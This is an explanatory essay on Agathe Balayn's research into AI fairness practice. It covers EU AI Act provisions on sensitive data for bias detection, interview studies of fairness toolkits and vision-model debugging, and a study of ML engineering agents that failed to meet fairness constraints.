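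They are cautious because of the risk of surveillance. If a minority is missing from the data, the obvious remedy is to collect more data about its members, who may have good reason to fear whoever collects it. One example they give is a start-up that agreed with Zimbabwe's government to gather facial images of people without their consent. But they also recognise that European activists have asked for statistics on identity to help prove discrimination, for instance by the police.

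The report proposes separating the measurement of discrimination from the building of systems that use race or gender. It would allow independent audits to use sensitive data under supervision, and it calls for research into audits that don't need such data. This would reduce the conflict but not remove it, and much depends on who holds the data. For example, an auditor could ask a sample of a bank's applicants for their ethnic origin, calculate the approval rates and delete the answers without showing them to the bank.

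The EU's 2024 Act instead let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if this was strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. Providers had to delete the data afterwards and could not give other parties access to it. These rules are serious safeguards against leaks and reuse, but they also leave the data with the company and make it harder for an outside auditor to check the company's results.

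The Omnibus widened this permission. The Commission had proposed extending it from high-risk providers to the providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked for a clearly limited scope, robust safeguards and a test of strict necessity, according to the National Law Review. Legislators kept that test. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the final rule as an extended legal basis for using sensitive data when "strictly necessary" to detect and reduce bias. The permission also moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, as shown by the updated reference in the Act's data protection clause in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

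The change may allow more companies to look for bias that they previously had no clear legal way to measure. But it does not help independent audits, and the company still makes the first judgement about what is strictly necessary.

### Following the supply chain

If Balayn and Gürses's production view is right, researchers should find that organisations that buy ready-made models often lack the information or bargaining power to test them on the people they serve. They should also find that each company in the supply chain can treat discrimination as someone else's job. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them, but the documentation helps only if it contains the information those companies need.

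Balayn has continued to study how companies produce AI. According to *Agathe Balayn*, a short profile in Internet Policy Review, she relies on in-depth qualitative research where people build these systems. Her supply chain interviews and her pig farming study both look beyond a single company. Such research can show where information gets lost between companies and who has the power to demand it. To find out how often those gaps lead to discrimination, researchers would also need data on how the finished systems affect people.

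## What developers do with fairness toolkits and failing vision models

When a law lets a company choose its fairness metric, an employee has to make that choice. Balayn has interviewed many such practitioners, who develop or evaluate machine learning models. Two of her studies are about unfairness and other social harms, and two are about image recognition software. In all four, practitioners had to decide whether a model was good enough to use.

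### What a toolkit changes

For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners to find out whether fairness toolkits make people think harder about harm. Twenty had used a toolkit (11 Fairlearn and nine AI Fairness 360), and the other ten had no practical experience with fairness.

Everyone started with the same task, in which a hospital wants to save money and asks whether machine learning could predict which patients will return within 30 days. The practitioners talked through what they would do, and the interviewers gave them ready-made code for the steps they mentioned. The experienced practitioners had their toolkit available. The newcomers did the task without one, then had a tutorial on one of the two toolkits. They then did a similar task, predicting who would make heavy use of medical services so that an insurer could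 set its prices.

Balayn and colleagues had planted problems in both datasets. In the first, they made a patient's region a close proxy for race. In the second, they removed some of the weight values, mostly women's. A practitioner who deleted every incomplete record would therefore remove many women from the data, much as in the welfare example from Balayn's thesis.

Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not readily think about fairness. Afterwards, they talked about unfair outputs, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and suggested ways to debias the model. Experienced practitioners used toolkits mainly to save time and to explain fairness to colleagues who don't write code.

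But 12 of the 30 used the toolkit uncritically. They ran every metric without asking what each one meant, or declared a model satisfactory once some arbitrarily chosen metrics reached a certain value. They included six of the ten newcomers to fairness, four of the nine people with up to a year's experience of it, and two of the 11 with more.

A toolkit can prompt practitioners to reflect on fairness, but it also turns a vague worry into a number they can act on, and some stop reflecting once they have the number. One participant said that fairness at many companies is "just a small checkbox". Another thought the main benefit of toolkits was to make people realise how difficult fairness is. Balayn and colleagues found no sign that toolkits made anyone more or less attentive to harms other than unfair outputs, such as any harm in an insurer setting prices this way at all. This is evidence against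 the stronger worry that toolkits make people forget those harms.

The study can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the teaching, because all the newcomers had a tutorial explaining fairness metrics before their second task. The interviewers asked directly about harms only after both tasks, which kept those questions from influencing the tasks. Even so, newcomers credited the discussion more than the toolkit for making them aware of harms, so a good lecture might have worked as well as Fairlearn.

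### Why practitioners differed

Which of the two toolkits people used made little difference. How they had learned about fairness seemed to matter more. Ten participants had discussed it with researchers or in interdisciplinary teams, and all ten judged metrics by the use case. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly through code looked at all of them without considering what they meant. Four people had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits, yet none of them mentioned any harms in the interview.

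The advice to put data quality first had misled some practitioners, who did not realise that a model's design can also cause unfairness. Balayn and Gürses had criticised EU policymakers for the same emphasis on data. Three others had read a well-known paper about the energy use of large language models and wrongly concluded that energy use was not a problem for smaller models.

Personal history also influenced how participants approached fairness. One participant belonged to several disadvantaged groups and felt obliged to work on fairness. All six women in the study were critical of their own practices and recognised various harms. The men varied more, but six women are too few to show that gender explains the difference.

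Employers often gave little support. Very few practitioners described a clear division of responsibility for harms, and several worked on the subject as volunteers within their organisations. Two said the decision to build a system depended mainly on whether it would save the business time or money. Practitioners could report a problem, but whoever had requested the model usually decided whether to release it. One practitioner thought a company could not admit to correcting a model's outputs after training, because the public would see this as adding bias.

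These interviews add some detail to Balayn and Gürses's argument about provider discretion. One employee may choose the company's metric by intuition. Balayn and colleagues quote a participant who would start with statistical parity and then "go down the list". A manager who has never heard of the alternatives may then approve the result.

### Bending the problem to fit the software

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) studied the same two toolkits. Their 11 interview participants had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. Each built a model to predict which Portuguese secondary school students needed extra tutoring, then spent half an hour exploring both toolkits before trying to apply one. In a separate survey, 56 practitioners gave usable answers.

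Some participants changed the problem to suit the software. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to sorting students into categories because the toolkits supported that better. The change can affect who gets help. A school with predicted grades can offer tutoring to the weakest students first and continue until the money runs out, but with two categories somebody has to set a cut-off in advance.

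Nine of the 11 treated sex as a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. None of the seven considered whether other columns might act as proxies.

Both studies found that newcomers relied on a toolkit to learn what fairness work consists of. Balayn and colleagues also compared practitioners with different backgrounds. Deng and colleagues describe people who were eager to consult teachers, lawyers and other experts, whereas most of Balayn's participants did not describe much effort to reach them. These findings may be compatible, since saying in an interview that you want an expert's help is easier than finding an expert at work. In Deng's survey, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem, and only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness.

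### Harms that toolkits don't measure

Balayn and Gadiraju (2025), in *Harmful Impacts of ML*, looked beyond unfair outputs to harms from badly defined tasks, unsuitable datasets and energy-hungry infrastructure. They interviewed 30 developers with varied education and experience and found misconceptions about harms and questionable ways of reducing them. The developers' concerns and practices followed no common standard.

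In the toolkit interviews, four participants suggested searching the research literature for smaller models that would use less energy. Another was slightly aware of a harm but did nothing about it because they lacked experience.

If developers have no shared standard, the public's protection depends partly on who builds the system. This supports Balayn and Gürses's case for limiting providers' discretion. But Balayn and Gadiraju used a convenience sample (people they could easily recruit), which is better for showing the variety of practices than for measuring how common each one is. The two studies also have the same number of participants and may share some, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. By 2025 Balayn was at Microsoft Research, where Fairlearn began, but the toolkit interviews took place in 2022, before she joined.

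### How practitioners search for failures in vision models

Practitioners also disagreed about when an image model is ready. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners from 17 organisations to imagine taking over a model from a departing intern. The model tells blind people which of five kinds of room they are in. The practitioners saw example photographs, the model's accuracy and a confusion matrix (a table of how often the model mistakes each kind of room for another). They then described how they would decide whether to release the model.

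The intern had collected the training photographs from the web, where rooms tend to be bright and professionally photographed. Blind users would take their own pictures at home. Testing on more web photographs would not reveal this difference, so a practitioner had to think of it. Three-quarters of the participants with moderate or high experience of computer vision discussed searching for hidden failures only when the interviewers prompted them. Just two worried about changes such as darker photographs.

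Most participants focused on mistakes they could see in the confusion matrix. One experienced participant said fairness was not a concern here, but another pointed out that what people call a kitchen or a dining room depends on their culture.

Software engineers normally form a hypothesis about the cause of a failure and test it before trying to fix it. These practitioners often skipped the test and instead changed the data or the model, retrained the model and checked whether it improved. Only three proposed a more direct check. For example, if the model seemed to recognise kitchens by their white surfaces, one of them would cover everything in the image that wasn't white. If the model then became more confident, it probably needed more photographs of kitchens in other colours.

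They had no common rule for when to stop, either. One wanted accuracy above 95% because the users' safety was at stake, while another wanted as much accuracy as possible. Others would leave the decision to the client or compare the model with human performance.

Researchers have published many such tools, but the participants used hardly any. The main exception was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. Balayn and colleagues blame a lack of awareness, and suggest that some practitioners lack the time or knowledge to look for the tools. But awareness would probably not be enough, because when the team showed unfamiliar, text-based explanations to the more experienced participants, only half could imagine using them.

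### Following a bug to its cause

Saliency maps are one kind of explainability method, a technique for describing how a model reaches its answers. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave practitioners a wider choice of such methods. They built a design probe, working software that researchers use to learn how people might use a new technology. In one-hour sessions, 18 practitioners used it to examine a model that identifies ten bird species.

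Balayn and her co-authors had planted several bugs. One concerned the pine grosbeak, whose males are red and females yellow. The training photographs showed the males, so the model learned to look for red. A practitioner could trace the bug in the following way:

1. The confusion matrix shows that the model mistakes some pine grosbeaks for American goldfinches, which are yellow.
2. Clicking on that cell brings up photographs of both species, with correct and incorrect answers side by side. Saliency maps highlight what influenced each answer.
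3. A list of features links red with the answer "pine grosbeak". To produce this list, crowd workers had named the things that the saliency maps highlighted, and software had calculated how often each went with each answer.
4. A reference page about the birds gives the difference between males and females.
5. The practitioner concludes that the training data lacks females. The remedy could be more photographs of them, or separate classes for males and females, which participants suggested.

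Two-thirds of the practitioners identified bugs. On average, participants found 3.5 bugs and ways to fix them, and some experienced participants found seven. A bug counted as half if the participant described it well but had no relevant fix.

The success rate does not show how much the explanations helped, because nobody searched for the same bugs without the probe. The interviewers also discussed four specific failures with participants after letting them explore freely. Three experienced participants found fewer than two bugs each. Balayn and colleagues left them out of the charts because these participants did not want to search for bugs by examining the model's features.

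Participants had most trouble with bugs that produced correct answers. For example, every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no photograph of another bird did, so the model could identify the woodpecker by the cactus. Participants did not think to look for such bugs unless prompted. Some toolkit users had made a similar mistake when they accepted a model because its fairness score looked good.

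Participants also sometimes trusted the explanations too much. Only two asked how the software calculated the saliency maps, and only four questioned whether the list of features reflected what the model used. One participant decided from a few images that the model relied too much on colour, found more images that seemed to confirm it, and stopped looking for other bugs.

### Does explainability contradict the critique?

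A footnote in *Beyond Debiasing* groups explainability with debiasing as approaches that put technology and service providers at the centre. Balayn published the bird study about seven months later, so she was developing a kind of tool that she and Gürses had criticised.

Her purpose was narrower than the one they criticised. In her thesis, Balayn separates the hazards of a model's faulty outputs from those of its goal and of how people develop and deploy it. She built diagnostic tools only for faulty outputs. A developer might learn from an explanation that a medical model relies on a pacemaker in an X-ray, which would help them repair the model. The explanation would not settle whether a hospital should use the model, or what a patient could do about a misdiagnosis.

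The probe is in some tension with the critique of debiasing, because it is for developers and gives no role to the people a model affects. Someone also has to decide which features are bugs. Developers can consult a reference page to decide this for birds, but no such page can settle whether a bank may judge applicants by their neighbourhood. If the bank makes that decision alone, explainability leaves it with as much discretion as debiasing does. The critique and the probe are compatible as long as nobody treats an explanation as proof that a system is fair.

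### What small interview studies can show

When all participants get the same task, researchers can compare their reasoning. If one person deletes incomplete records and another first checks whose records they are, the difference comes from the people and not the data. Even a small study can show that a mistake occurs and record the reasoning behind it, which is often what the designer of a toolkit or a course needs to know.

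The study can't establish how often practitioners make the mistake of taking a fairness toolkit at face value. Six of ten newcomers did so, compared with two of the 11 most experienced practitioners. Even if these had been random samples, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83% for newcomers and 5% to 48% for the most experienced group. The ranges overlap, so the study suggests that experience matters but does not prove it. Balayn and colleagues call for quantitative studies to check their results.

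The samples were not random, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. Many people joined the toolkit study because they wanted to learn about harms, so they may have been more thoughtful than the average developer, but they had only an hour or two and no colleagues or patients to consult. The evidence about employers comes from what participants said about their jobs, so researchers would have to follow real projects to see how a deadline or a manager changes a decision.

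### When AI agents build the model

A developer can now hand the whole job to an AI agent, which writes and tests the code for a model from a dataset and a description of the task. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, asked two such agents, AIDE and MLZero, to build software that detects skin cancer from photographs. The training data included each patient's skin tone. They tried four instructions, each more specific than the last, and ran each agent seven times per instruction:

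| Instruction | What AIDE's programs did | What MLZero's programs did |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classifier | Ignored skin tone | About half used skin tone as an input, but none tried to improve fairness |
| Also be fair towards skin tone | Ignored skin tone | Used skin tone as an input and gave the diagnoses new weights, regardless of skin tone |
| Also minimise the performance gap between light and dark skin | 3 of 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | 2 of 7 reported performance for each group |
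| Also consider some suggested debiasing methods | All 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | 2 of 7 gave skin-tone groups new weights |

Even the most detailed instruction did not make the agents' models fairer. The agents that tried to debias usually gave more weight to images of rarer skin tones, but the resulting models often did little better than guessing on the darkest skin. Programs written by human experts were more accurate and fairer. Those programs also used a technical method, selecting the model version with the best compromise between overall performance and the gap between groups, so the result is evidence against these agents rather than against debiasing in general.

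The agents behaved like the developers Balayn studied in two ways. Like the newcomers before their tutorial, AIDE did nothing about fairness when the task didn't mention it. Like the practitioners who took toolkits at face value, both agents sometimes applied a standard method that did not solve the problem. The newcomers responded better to guidance, since a short tutorial got them discussing metrics, while a plain request to be fair did not lead either agent to measure fairness.

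Richter and colleagues tested only one medical task, and the agents ran on OpenAI models from the GPT-4.1 generation, which are now well out of date. Newer agents may do better. The experiment also can't test Balayn's findings about why people differ, since the agents had no colleagues to learn from and no employer to reward or discourage the work. The experiment gave them no reason to question the task, whereas a practitioner might question an insurer's request for a pricing model.
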